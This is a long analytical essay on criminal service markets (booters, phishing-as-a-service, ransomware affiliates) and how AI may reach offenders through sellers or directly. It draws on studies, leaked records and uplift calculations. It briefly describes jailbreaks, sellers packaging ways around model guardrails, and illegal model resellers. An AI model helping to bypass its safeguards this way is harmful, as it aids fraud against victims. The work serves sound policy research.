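# Criminal service markets as a channel for AI misuse

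## How crime services work and what uplift means

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of a working criminal capability, with upkeep and support, to people who did not build it. Someone who wants to disconnect a rival from an online game can pay a website a few dollars to do it, and a fraudster who cannot write software can rent fake login pages by the month. The sellers are intermediaries who specialize in packaging tools, infrastructure or access for offenders.

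A new capability such as AI can increase crime if many individuals adopt it themselves or if a few sellers package it for everyone else. Who can intervene depends on which of these happens. When offenders use AI directly, the main obstacle is the model's guardrails, which are the training, filters and account rules that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Some offenders look for a jailbreak, a way to make a model answer requests that its guardrails should refuse. Others use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer's control. When sellers package AI, police may find a choke point, a resource that many offenders need and few suppliers provide, so that removing it affects many offenders at once.

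*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI on underground forums, describes two hypothetical extremes. In one, AI agents turn today's criminal services into a "crime gang in a box" that a single person could buy and run. In the other, individuals use chatbots to write code a little faster or to start out with a little less skill, and the trade stays organised much as it is.

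### From lone experimenters to rented services

According to Hughes and colleagues, cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s was mostly the work of a small number of fairly skilled people who built their own tools and tried them out on corporate and government networks. The web brought in many more people, who learned by running programs that others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. These programs were hard to use, so some people began selling help with configuring and operating them. As the tools improved, producers found that they earned more by selling access and help together than by selling the tool.

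The Blackhole exploit kit, an early success, infected computers through flaws in their software. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) describes it as the most popular service of its kind from 2010 until its operator's arrest in 2013. Customers could lease such kits for a period of time or a set number of infections.

These customers pay in large part for upkeep. A crypter, for example, disguises malicious software from antivirus products, and it has little value once antivirus companies learn to recognise the disguise. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), which follows threads on the Russian-language forum exploit.in from 2020 to 2025, finds that a crypter's value to buyers depends on continuous maintenance and trusted delivery. Sellers put down security deposits, buyers pay through escrow, and forum moderators step into disputes.

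The shift to services is easy to overstate, though. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two studies that searched underground forums for "as-a-service" advertisements and found only a limited number, despite clear signs of specialisation. One study suggested that the critical parts of a crime may be hard to outsource. Another possible explanation in *Entanglement* is that many of the tasks need IT skills but no secrecy, so a criminal group can hire an ordinary contractor who may never learn what the work is for. A general-purpose AI model could plausibly replace that contractor, again without involving a criminal seller.

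### Booters, phishing kits and ransomware

A booter, or stresser, is a website that launches DDoS attacks for paying customers. A DDoS attack floods a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual price at a few dollars a month to start, or around $20 for unlimited monthly use. The typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. It is often too weak to bring down a major site, but it can bring down a home connection or an unprotected server. That is enough for customers who want to win an online game or disrupt a school exam. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

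Many booter operators started out as customers. Some of them own little of what they sell, because large booters supply attacks to smaller ones through an automated connection, leaving the smaller site as a shopfront. Many also sit behind ordinary commercial protection services such as Cloudflare, which conceal where the site is hosted and shield it from competitors' attacks. Operators used to take cards and PayPal, but after payment companies and others intervened they moved to cryptocurrency. Most earn trivial sums, while a few have made thousands of dollars a month. At the top end, Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports on a booter that US authorities seized in September 2026. Security experts credited it with more than 550,000 users and prices from €25 to €19,999. (A user count of that kind probably includes many people who registered and never attacked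 anyone.)

Phishing kits serve customers who want passwords. A kit contains ready-made fake login pages and software that collects what victims type into them. Someone who buys only the kit still has to find hosting and keep the pages working. Phishing-as-a-service customers instead rent the kit by subscription, with hosting, updates and support included. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* describes one such service, Tycoon 2FA, whose main developer had partners for marketing, payments and technical support. Its customers got a dashboard that listed the accounts they had captured.

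Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In ransomware-as-a-service, an operator supplies the ransomware and affiliates use it to attack victims for a share of the ransom. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes how they divide the work. The operator develops and runs the ransomware, often with a payment site where attackers and victims communicate. The affiliate breaks into the victim's network, deploys the ransomware and negotiates the ransom. Some affiliates skip the break-in by buying access from an initial access broker, who sells entry to networks that have already been breached.

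A ransomware victim who considers paying will often hire a legitimate professional negotiator, who talks to the attackers, buys the cryptocurrency through an exchange or trading desk, and sends it. The ransomware operator then splits the money with the affiliate. An analysis of payments to the LockBit group, cited by Cable and colleagues, found that 20 percent went to the operators and 80 percent to the affiliate. Across groups, the affiliate's percentage tends to rise with the size of the ransom, and affiliates move freely between groups. Unlike a booter service, which charges its customer a small fee whatever happens, a ransomware operator earns money only when an affiliate succeeds, and the affiliate usually gets the larger share.

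### One phishing fraud from kit to cash-out

A single fraud usually draws on several of these businesses. Suppose an offender wants to divert a company's invoice payments. He rents a phishing kit, perhaps Tycoon 2FA, and a cheap virtual computer to work from, perhaps from RedVDS. Microsoft says criminals have used the two together. He pays another service to send the emails in bulk. An employee at the target company clicks a link in one of them, sees what looks like a routine sign-in page, and enters a password and a login code. The kit captures both, and the offender can now get into the employee's mailbox.

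He can now sell the access, perhaps to a ransomware affiliate, and leave the remaining risk to the buyer. Buyers are not hard to find. Marjanov and Hutchings's *SoK*, a review of fifteen years of research, describes how stolen data grew from a nuisance caused by a few opportunists into an organised and profitable economy. Alternatively, he can use the mailbox himself and send one of the company's customers new bank details for the next invoice. The customer then pays into the account of a money mule, someone who lends or rents out a bank account, and the mule takes a cut and passes on the rest.

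The fraudster has relied on a kit developer, a computer rental business, a bulk mailer and a mule, and may have built nothing himself. AI could write him a more convincing email, but it would help much less with the mule's work. Hughes and colleagues argue that the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out is a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. If they are right, much better emails might only modestly increase the amount of money stolen.

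### Uplift and its three parts

Uplift is how much more harm an offender can do with a tool than with the alternatives already available. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of open-weight models, uses the word in nearly this sense and gives web search as an example of an alternative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the same idea marginal risk and says the baseline can be older technology, closed models or something else, provided the analyst specifies it. The paper checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against its framework and found six incomplete.

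The alternatives here include everything sold on the criminal market. A chatbot that can produce a passable fake login page gives very little uplift to someone who can already rent a better one with support. It may give substantial uplift to someone who has no contacts, no money or no trust in criminal sellers. The comparison also changes over time. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable flaws in software. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named the same task as one where evidence of meaningful help from AI was particularly strong.

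Total harm has three parts, and a tool can raise any of them:

expected harm = number of offenders × attacks per offender × average harm per attack

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 offenders each make ten attacks a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The average harm is $100 per attack, and the yearly total is $1 million. If AI raises the number of offenders, the attacks per offender, and the average harm per attack by 20 percent each, the total rises by about 73 percent because the increases multiply.

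The parts are not independent, however. Suppose instead that AI doubles the number of offenders, and that the newcomers try as often as existing offenders but succeed only a quarter as often. The newcomers add $250,000 in harm, an increase of only 25 percent. An offender who switches from a rented service to a chatbot and does the same damage as before adds no harm, even though a survey of AI use among criminals would count him.

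Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built the most detailed version of this calculation. They divide harm per attack into the chance of success and the damage from a success, which gives them four factors. They then break the chance of success into the steps of an attack, each of which has to work:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

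Each term is the probability that a step works given that the one before it did. Perfect AI help with a step that already works 95 times in 100 raises the overall chance of success by only about 5 percent, but the same help with a step that works one time in ten could raise it tenfold. To save effort, the team did not ask its experts about steps with a starting probability of 85 percent or more.

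Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of their nine attack scenarios. No single factor dominated across the scenarios. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one. This disagreement makes it harder to compare sellers with individuals, because the number of offenders is what a cheap, easy service would most obviously change.

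### What each kind of evidence can show

No source covers all offenders, but forums come closest. Hughes and colleagues used a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages, in which researchers can read what people ask for, advertise, praise and mock. The collection covers forums open to anyone, so it leaves out invite-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who only talk in private. A post about a tool also doesn't show that anyone used it to commit a crime. Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of posts is evidence too, since real gains from AI should have produced a trade in guides and add-ons. That argument seems reasonable for small-time sellers who depend on advertising, but much weaker for a closed group with every reason to keep quiet.

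There is also little research on forums in languages other than English. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 99 articles and found that 96 percent focused on English-language forums. About three quarters of the articles did not check their results against an outside source. Closed forums in other languages are hard to get into, and copying their posts is even harder. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years collecting about 1.3 million posts from one Russian-English forum without losing their access.

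Leaked databases are much better evidence about money, because they can contain purchases and private messages that show who paid, how much and how often. But each one shows a business that somebody happened to breach, as it was at that moment, and other businesses may have been run differently. Cryptocurrency records have a similar bias. Cable and colleagues assembled about $917 million in likely ransomware payments and traced $401 million of it to a single source that probably belonged to one negotiator. Payment records also leave out victims who refused to pay.

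Companies can report only what passes through their own systems. Microsoft can count the phishing emails it blocks and the customers it protects, and an AI developer can examine the accounts on its own service, but neither can observe an open-weight model running on an offender's computer. Hughes, Collier and Thomas add that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Even an accurate report of AI use does not establish why attacks rose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more recorded attacks could reflect AI assistance or simply better detection. Capability tests avoid that problem because they measure what a model can do under set conditions, but this also means they cannot show how many offenders use the model or what those offenders would have done without it.

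Takedowns come closer to an experiment. When police remove a service, researchers can run an interrupted time series, which compares the trend after an event with a prediction based on the earlier trend and seasonal patterns. If attacks fall well below the prediction, customers could not easily replace the service. The main complication is displacement, in which offenders move to another service, method or target after an intervention. Because of displacement, a single dataset can mislead in either direction about whether the intervention worked. Vu and colleagues therefore combined attack records from academic and industry sources with the booters' own published attack counts, visits to the seized websites, and users' conversations on forums and Telegram.

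## Economic reasons to expect AI to reach offenders through sellers, or directly

Forecasts about AI and cybercrime disagree over who will use AI and how much it will change. Under the seller hypothesis, specialists will build AI into services, and most offenders will pay for those services. Under the direct-help hypothesis, AI will do so much for individuals that they no longer need the specialists. Under the marginal-skill hypothesis, AI will change little because technical skill was never the main limit on cybercrime. All three depend on what it takes to start and sustain a criminal business, which researchers were studying long before chatbots.

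### How a cybercrime grows, and what stops it

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a crime into six stages. The first is preconditions, the infrastructure and circumstances that make the crime possible. Would-be offenders then face barriers to entry, such as a skill or resource they lack. Those who get in look for pathways to scale, meaning ways to go from a few victims to many. Bottlenecks slow them down. Growth also depends on weak defenders, who may be absent or unable to respond effectively. The last stage is saturation, when competition or a shortage of victims limits the crime's growth.

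Booters illustrate these stages. The preconditions were badly secured computers that attackers could misuse and gamers who would pay for attacks. The barrier to entry was obtaining attack capacity. Operators scaled up by renting the same capacity to many customers, who needed no technical skill. Their bottleneck was finding competent people to manage the servers. Defenders were weak partly because customers believed, usually correctly, that their own attacks were too petty to interest the police. Saturation follows when booters compete for the same vulnerable machines and the same customers.

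The effect of AI depends on which stage it changes. A chatbot that writes code could bring in newcomers if coding is the barrier to entry. If the bottleneck is server management, the chatbot will do little until it can manage servers. AI could even make saturation come sooner, because people who receive many more scam messages may become harder to fool.

Criminals also have to pay for their experiments themselves. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the *Silicon den* team point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, and is trying to run "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall." Criminals are therefore very unlikely to develop leading AI models of their own. Hughes and colleagues think that essentially nobody in the underground has the money or knowledge to do so, so both sellers and individuals have to adapt models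 made by legitimate companies and open-source communities. They add that criminal innovations usually take a long time to mature and that many fail before they scale. A few quiet years after the release of ChatGPT are therefore weaker evidence against any of the three hypotheses than they might seem.

### The dull work behind a criminal service

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who ran booters and on archived posts from forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on routine upkeep. They rented and configured servers, moved when a hosting company banned them, dealt with payment problems and answered confused customers. The largest booters had dozens of servers. Customers noticed this work mainly when it stopped, and they could then quickly switch to a competitor.

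The work brings little prestige among hackers, and it eventually wears people out. One interviewee lost all motivation after almost a year of running a booter, complaining that the job was not challenging enough. Another had enjoyed earning money while sitting in a chair and smoking marijuana. Collier and colleagues argue that boredom leads to burnout, which leads people to withdraw their services. If so, a market that looks large and resilient may depend on a few people who would rather do something else.

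Maintenance also helps explain why these markets become concentrated. A service that suddenly becomes popular can run out of capacity, and its customers may take the downtime as a sign of a scam. The few operators who keep up with demand continue to grow. This is one reason small booters resell the attacks of large ones. One provider said that 70 percent of its attack power came from other sites.

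AI could strengthen or weaken this concentration. Collier and colleagues report that groups had generally failed to automate their upkeep because they lacked the technical skill. An AI agent that could watch servers and answer customers might save a good operator from burnout and keep the service running longer. The same agent might also let a customer run the service at home and cancel the subscription. Neither the operator nor the customer could automate everything, however, because a hosting company can still ban them.

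### Why sellers might be the main channel

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, has forecast a market in criminal AI services since at least January 2024. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it judged it almost certain that capable groups would make money from AI-enabled tools by giving access to "anyone willing to pay." In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it said skilled criminals would probably focus on getting around the safeguards of AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then offer the results as a service. Customers, including novices, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers, would become more capable, though from a low starting point.

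If an AI company keeps blocking jailbreaks, someone has to keep finding new ones. A seller can do this once for a hundred customers who would otherwise each have to do it themselves. Better guardrails could therefore make crime harder for offenders overall while making a competent seller more valuable to those who remain.

There is also good precedent for sellers bringing a capability to a much larger group. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* describes how a clever technique may at first serve only its inventor, in a few serious crimes, and do much more harm once somebody packages it for others. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of trade on anonymous online markets, likewise describes outsourcing as a way to lower entry barriers for aspiring criminals. It also examines which parts of a crime specialists have successfully turned into products. The seller hypothesis depends on AI being useful in at least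 one of the parts that can be sold.

The history of Zeus is probably the best argument for expecting AI to reach offenders through sellers. Zeus, malicious software that stole banking passwords, appeared in 2007. It originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy, and buyers had to configure it for each bank they wanted to target. After its source code leaked, nobody needed to pay for the program. Yet Collier and colleagues recount that a market grew up in which customers paid a monthly fee for someone else to configure and maintain it.

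Open-weight models resemble the leaked Zeus code, since adapting one to a particular fraud and keeping it working takes effort that somebody could sell. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike Zeus, can at least help users set it up.

### Why individuals might stop needing sellers

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment also supports the idea that AI helps offenders directly. The agency judged that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals, and that publicly available models already largely remove the need for offenders to build their own for simple operations such as targeted phishing. For less-skilled offenders, it expected the largest gains in phishing and other deception, moderate gains in malicious software, and none in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others after a break-in). The agency can consistently hold both views, because a novice could write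 the phishing email with an ordinary chatbot and still rent the fake login page.

AI may appeal to an individual as much for reasons of trust as of price. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, calls it a paradox that cybercrime industrialised on such a scale among people who have every reason to distrust one another. Buyers risk being cheated. Collier and colleagues quote a booter user who had waited through more than a week of downtime, received half of the promised servers and asked for a refund. The seller agreed, then blocked the user and suspended the service, and the user could not go to court.

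An offender who uses an AI model directly avoids the risk that a seller will take a deposit and disappear. However, the company behind the model can close the offender's account and may hold records of what they asked. Hughes and colleagues point out that law enforcement could use chatbots to monitor offenders. Offenders can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but they must then set it up themselves.

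AI companies have evidence that many offenders already use AI models directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent had used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement. These users dealt with the model directly, but much of what they wrote could have gone into products for sale. A crypter developer who consults a chatbot, for example, is both a direct user and a seller. Account counts therefore cannot show whether AI reaches offenders directly or through sellers without information about what the account holders did next.

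The direct-help hypothesis also becomes more plausible as models take over more of an attack. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. By December 2026 it had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warned that progress in the most capable models had changed the risks for every organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also presents particularly strong evidence that AI helps find software flaws. An offender whose model can find a way into a system may have less reason to buy access from a broker. But greater capability does not by itself make sellers unnecessary, because they can use the same models.

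### Why skill may never have been the main limit

Researchers connected to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre have made most of the case for the marginal-skill hypothesis. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that victims and others describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and they trace this to incentives to misrepresent ordinary events. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data may look less careless if the attacker seems highly skilled. If people generally overestimate the skill behind cybercrime, they will also overestimate what happens when AI makes skill easier to obtain.

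Hughes and colleagues argue that coding is a fairly marginal skill in the cybercrime economy. Offenders mostly reuse code, website templates and fraud scripts that already circulate, and success in a criminal service depends more on logistics, administration and business sense. The underground rarely invents new classes of attack, and new techniques usually come from academics, security companies and governments. Using a booter already required almost no skill, so AI cannot lower that requirement much further.

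They also argue that newcomers join hacking communities partly for friends, status and a sense of identity, and learn from other members along the way. A chatbot that teaches the same techniques would replace only part of what these communities offer. Their main advice to policymakers and industry is "don't panic," although they still consider guardrails useful for making misuse harder.

The marginal-skill hypothesis is that coding skill was not the main limit on cybercrime, so AI will change little. The claim about the past is better supported than the forecast and may well be true, but the forecast does not follow from it, because AI can do more than write code. Hughes and colleagues themselves expect that software for project management, finance and server administration could make criminal businesses more efficient, and that translation could help them reach new victims and workers. If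 logistics was the main limit, AI tools for logistics might matter a great deal.

Booter operators and others were also found to have left dull work unautomated because they lacked technical skill, so a lack of skill may have indirectly held back their growth. Offenders can also benefit from working faster without learning anything new. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) identifies this as the main effect, judging that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of what attackers do but unlikely to change what they want. This would mean more attacks per offender, and so more total harm, even if the number of offenders stayed the same.

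### The stand-alone complex and vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues gave one of their two scenarios a deliberately pompous name from science fiction and the other a faintly ridiculous one.

The stand-alone complex is the scenario with the most change. In this scenario, AI agents become capable enough for someone to package the functions of a criminal group as a largely autonomous product, a "crime gang in a box." One person could then run an operation that now takes several people and several rented services. Hughes and colleagues compare the size of this change to the rise of crime-as-a-service. They expect some human work to remain, because improvised tools break and defenders respond, and they expect fierce competition for infected machines, hosting, payment channels and customers. The name comes from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which waves of crime seem to emerge from nowhere.

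In the vibercrime scenario, offenders adopt AI piecemeal for coding and simple automation, and the organisation of the market stays largely as it is. The name comes from "vibe coding," which means describing a program to an AI system in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code it returns. Skilled developers become modestly more productive, although they lose some of the gain to checking the output. Less-skilled people enter the market more easily and produce a glut of poor services running on code they do not understand. Hughes and colleagues also say that starting and expanding a criminal business could require drastically fewer staff. This is hard to reconcile with a largely unchanged market, because a business that needs far fewer staff may also hire fewer outside specialists.

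The scenarios differ in how much the market changes, but that does not determine whether offenders get AI through sellers or directly. Someone could sell the crime gang in a box and become an extremely important seller, and the buyer might then need no one else's service. An individual could also assemble the equivalent from legitimate tools, as the direct-help hypothesis would suggest. Vibercrime is closest to the marginal-skill hypothesis, but it also leaves room for sellers who use AI quietly and offer much the same products as before.

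### An invented make-or-buy example

A simple calculation helps to show what would make an offender build a tool with AI or continue to pay a seller. Suppose the offender can do either and cares only about cost. Building is cheaper when

F/T + m < p + s

Here F is the cost of building the tool, T is the number of months it is used, and m is the monthly cost of upkeep. The subscription price is p, and s is the monthly cost of trusting a seller, including the average loss from fraud and downtime. In this invented example, F is $10,000, T is 10, m is $1,000, p is $500 and s is $100.

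| Situation | Building, per month | Buying, per month | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Without AI | $1,000 + $1,000 = $2,000 | $500 + $100 = $600 | Buy |
| AI cuts the building cost by 75% | $250 + $1,000 = $1,250 | $500 + $100 = $600 | Buy |
| AI cuts upkeep by 75% as well | $250 + $250 = $500 | $500 + $100 = $600 | Build |
| The seller then lowers the price to $300 | $250 + $250 = $500 | $300 + $100 = $400 | Buy |
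| The cost of trust then rises to $250 | $250 + $250 = $500 | $300 + $250 = $550 | Build |

Even if AI made the tool free to build, upkeep alone would cost the offender $1,000 a month, and buying would still be the better option. The Zeus users were in a similar position after the leak. Building becomes the better option only once AI also takes over most of the maintenance, so the direct-help hypothesis depends heavily on whether AI can do the work that Collier and colleagues describe.

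The seller can use AI too. Suppose the seller has the same building and upkeep costs as the offender but spreads them over 20 customers. AI cuts the seller's monthly cost from $2,000 to $500, or from $100 to $25 per customer. If the seller passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only $75, to $425. Buying then costs $525, slightly more than building. The offender who builds saves more from AI because the seller was already splitting the cost among many customers.

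A fall to $300 would require the seller to accept a smaller profit. Competition could force this, since AI also makes it cheaper to set up as a seller. With building and upkeep costs both down by 75 percent, any price cut of more than 20 percent makes buying cheaper again. But a rush of new sellers might include more frauds and more people who cannot fix their own products. That would raise the cost of trust, as in the last row of the table. (If AI cut building and upkeep by more than 95 percent, building would win even against a free service, because the buyer would still bear the original $100 cost of trust.)

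The length of use also matters. If both costs fall by 75 percent and the seller's price stays the same, building is cheaper than buying only for someone who will use the tool for more than about seven months. For a single month, building costs $2,750 and buying costs $600. So the same AI system might lead a persistent fraudster to build, while a teenager who wants to win a game this weekend keeps buying.

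None of these switches measures uplift. In the third row of the table, AI has reduced the cost of building by $1,500 a month, but the offender would not have built at the old price. His cheapest option has fallen from $600 to $500, so he saves $100. If he must also spend $3,000 a month on finding victims and cashing out, whichever tool he uses, his total cost falls from $3,600 to $3,500, or less than 3 percent. A believer in the marginal-skill hypothesis could accept every other number in the example and still expect very little additional crime.

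The calculation assumes that the homemade tool is as good as the rented one and that the offender knows where to find a seller. It also leaves out differences between crimes. A 75 percent cut in upkeep is more plausible when upkeep is mostly labour. A language model can easily write the text for a phishing campaign, but it cannot produce the attack capacity that a booter needs. AI may well help sellers in one market and replace them in another. Economic theory shows which costs matter, but not which of them AI will reduce most.

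### What would distinguish the hypotheses

Plenty of evidence about criminal AI use is consistent with all three hypotheses. A well-written phishing email, for example, could come from an individual with a chatbot, from a seller's software, or from an experienced fraudster who would have sent a slightly worse email without AI.

A more distinctive prediction of the seller hypothesis is that offenders will keep paying for specialised AI services after they first try AI, because these services continue to do something that ordinary models do not. When police close an important service, its customers should carry out fewer attacks and have trouble replacing it with a general-purpose model.

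If the direct-help hypothesis is right, sellers should lose customers to AI while attacks hold steady or increase. People with no history of buying criminal services should start carrying out attacks that previously required a specialist. Takedowns should become less effective over time, because more of the displaced customers can build a replacement. Changes in the guardrails of widely used models should visibly affect attacks, at least until offenders can move to an equally good open-weight model.

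If the marginal-skill hypothesis is right, nearly every offender might use AI without much change in the number of offenders or the losses they cause. New models should have little effect on either. Pressure on hosting, payments and cashing out should have a larger effect, because those parts of the business limit its growth. A large rise in harm caused by AI would therefore count against the hypothesis, but widespread use of AI would not.

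The first reports from late 2026 offer some evidence for both routes. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were taking AI hacking frameworks built for security testing and running them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Using a ready-made framework with an open model looks like direct help from AI. The resellers are intermediaries, but their service falls short of crime-as-a-service because they sell access to a model, which the customer still has to turn into an attack.

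The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their AI agents' tools gave them no new capability, which fits the marginal-skill hypothesis fairly well. Its statement that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence while lowering their costs fits the hypothesis less well. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could still consist largely of existing offenders changing their methods, so it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis only if AI also increased the total number of attacks. Hughes and colleagues' forum data end in July 2026, two months before the rise the NCSC describes.

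## What leaked records and sales data show about sellers and buyers

Hacks, leaks and police seizures have exposed the records of several criminal services. Most of these records predate useful AI, so they cannot show what AI has changed. They provide a baseline for judging any uplift from AI, because they show what offenders could already buy and what they still had to do themselves.

### Booters: the customer only has to pay

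A booter customer types a target into a web form, and the booter carries out the attack. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) analysed leaked databases from two booters, Asylum Stresser and Lizard Stresser. They had no leak from a third, which they call VDO, but its site publicly listed logged-in users and current attacks, and they copied those lists every ten minutes for eight weeks.

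| Booter | Period | Accounts | Paying subscribers | Revenue | Attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asylum Stresser | Oct 2011–Mar 2013 | 26,075 | 3,963 | $35,382 | 483,373 |
| Lizard Stresser | Dec 2014–Jan 2015 | 12,935 | 176 | $3,368 | 15,998 |
| VDO | Dec 2014–Feb 2015 | 11,975 | 2,779 | $52,773 (estimate) | 138,010 |

Asylum earned about $2,000 a month, or 7 cents per attack. VDO took in more in eight weeks than Asylum did in 18 months, but still only about 38 cents per attack. Some attacks may have come from free trials. Booters this small could not afford their own credit card processing accounts, which cost other illicit businesses around $25,000 to $50,000. That could have used up everything Asylum earned.

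A few booters earned much more. TwBooter, whose leaked database Karami and McCoy analysed in 2013, earned over $7,500 a month and launched more than 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in under two months. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the leaked database of another booter, vDOS, showed about $600,000 in revenue over two years and tens of thousands of paying customers. VDO was probably the same service, since the label is the first three characters of its domain name. If so, the outside estimate, equivalent to about $29,000 a month, was close to the $25,000 a month in the leaked records.

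Customers may have found it harder to pay for attacks than to launch them. About 15 percent of Asylum's account holders and 23 percent of VDO's bought a subscription, and both services accepted PayPal at least some of the time. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2 percent of its account holders paid. Of its 225 support tickets, 42 asked about using PayPal. The comparison is imperfect because Lizard Stresser's operators had just attacked the Xbox and PlayStation networks at Christmas, and the publicity probably attracted people who were merely curious. Its database also covers only the first two weeks of business.

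These records are more useful for counting attacks than for counting people or measuring damage. One person can open several accounts, and security researchers open them too. Members of the anti-DDoS community vetted the Asylum database by finding their own test accounts in it. An attack log doesn't show whether the target went offline. Curated Intelligence's *Analyzing DDoS-as-a-Service customer databases* (2023) describes an analysis that distinguishes people who had an account, people who paid and people who attacked in a later leak, from stresser.gg.

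### RaccoonO365: many emails, few stolen logins

A phishing customer has more left to do than a booter customer. RaccoonO365 was a phishing-as-a-service business that stole Microsoft 365 logins until Microsoft disrupted it in September 2025. Subscribers got the text of fraudulent emails, fake Microsoft login pages, a help desk, and a tool that accepted up to 9,000 target addresses a day, according to Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365*. Microsoft's investigators bought a kit for about $400 and used it to phish themselves. They found that it relied entirely on fooling people, not on any flaw in Microsoft's software.

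The service's Telegram group had more than 850 members, but Microsoft estimates that it sold only 100 to 200 subscriptions, for at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency. That is 12 to 24 subscriptions for every 100 members, similar to the rates at the two booters that accepted PayPal. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one person could buy several subscriptions and some members were presumably investigators.

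These few subscribers sent hundreds of millions of emails in a year. That number is plausible, because 100 people using their full daily allowance would send about 330 million. Yet they are known to have stolen logins from just over 5,000 Microsoft customers, or about one for every 40,000 emails even if the total was only 200 million. The true yield may be higher, because Microsoft can't count thefts it didn't detect.

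RaccoonO365 subscribers could therefore send plenty of phishing emails, but they still had to get past filters and persuade people. AI could help with persuasion by improving the writing. However, the kit already included the text, so the seller could improve it once for every subscriber, as the seller hypothesis would predict.

The subscribers still had to find addresses to target and then make money from the logins. Microsoft's figures work out at roughly 25 to 50 known logins per subscription, but they don't show what anyone earned from the logins.

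### Conti: a ransomware seller with a payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups until a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats in February 2022, in response to Russia's invasion. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 168,000 messages sent under 463 aliases from mid-2020 on.

In its leaked chats, Conti resembles an ordinary software company. One manager, known as mango, listed five teams with 81 people and a monthly payroll of $146,294, an average of about $1,800 per person. The main team had 52 people, and 16 others worked on reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). These teams were only part of Conti.

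Conti's recruiters used ordinary Russian job sites as well as criminal forums. Some of the people they hired didn't know what they were working on, and wondered why their employer paid in cryptocurrency and wouldn't tell them its name. Conti was more open on RAMP, a forum that allowed ransomware advertisements. It looked for people who could get past security software, people who controlled networks of infected computers, and spammers who could write convincing emails to individual targets.

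Gray and colleagues conclude that the most important members were the managers who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. This fits the argument from research on booters that criminal services depend heavily on dull administrative work. But the finding may partly reflect the source, because staff used the main leaked channel to ask for their pay.

The team also used the leak to trace ransoms. It looked for Bitcoin addresses that had sent money, directly or indirectly, to an address in the chats, had split a payment by an exact multiple of 5 percent, and had received almost all their funds from a low-risk exchange or from one large unidentified source. It found 75 such addresses, which had received $83.9 million in likely ransom payments not previously identified. Of this, $57.4 million probably went to Conti and $26.5 million to Ryuk, its predecessor. Including ransoms already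 known, Conti's identified income was $77.9 million, and its expenses were $31.2 million.

Comparing the $77.9 million in identified ransoms with Conti's recorded expenses makes the group look more profitable than the evidence supports, because affiliates took much of the income. When Conti split a ransom, it most often kept 20 percent. Twenty percent of $77.9 million is about $16 million, only half of the recorded expenses. Conti probably kept more than that because its own staff carried out many attacks, and the researchers probably missed many ransoms. Only 17 of 32 known Conti ransom addresses showed an exact split, so a method that looks for exact splits would miss many payments. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put Conti's proceeds at $180 million in 2021 alone.

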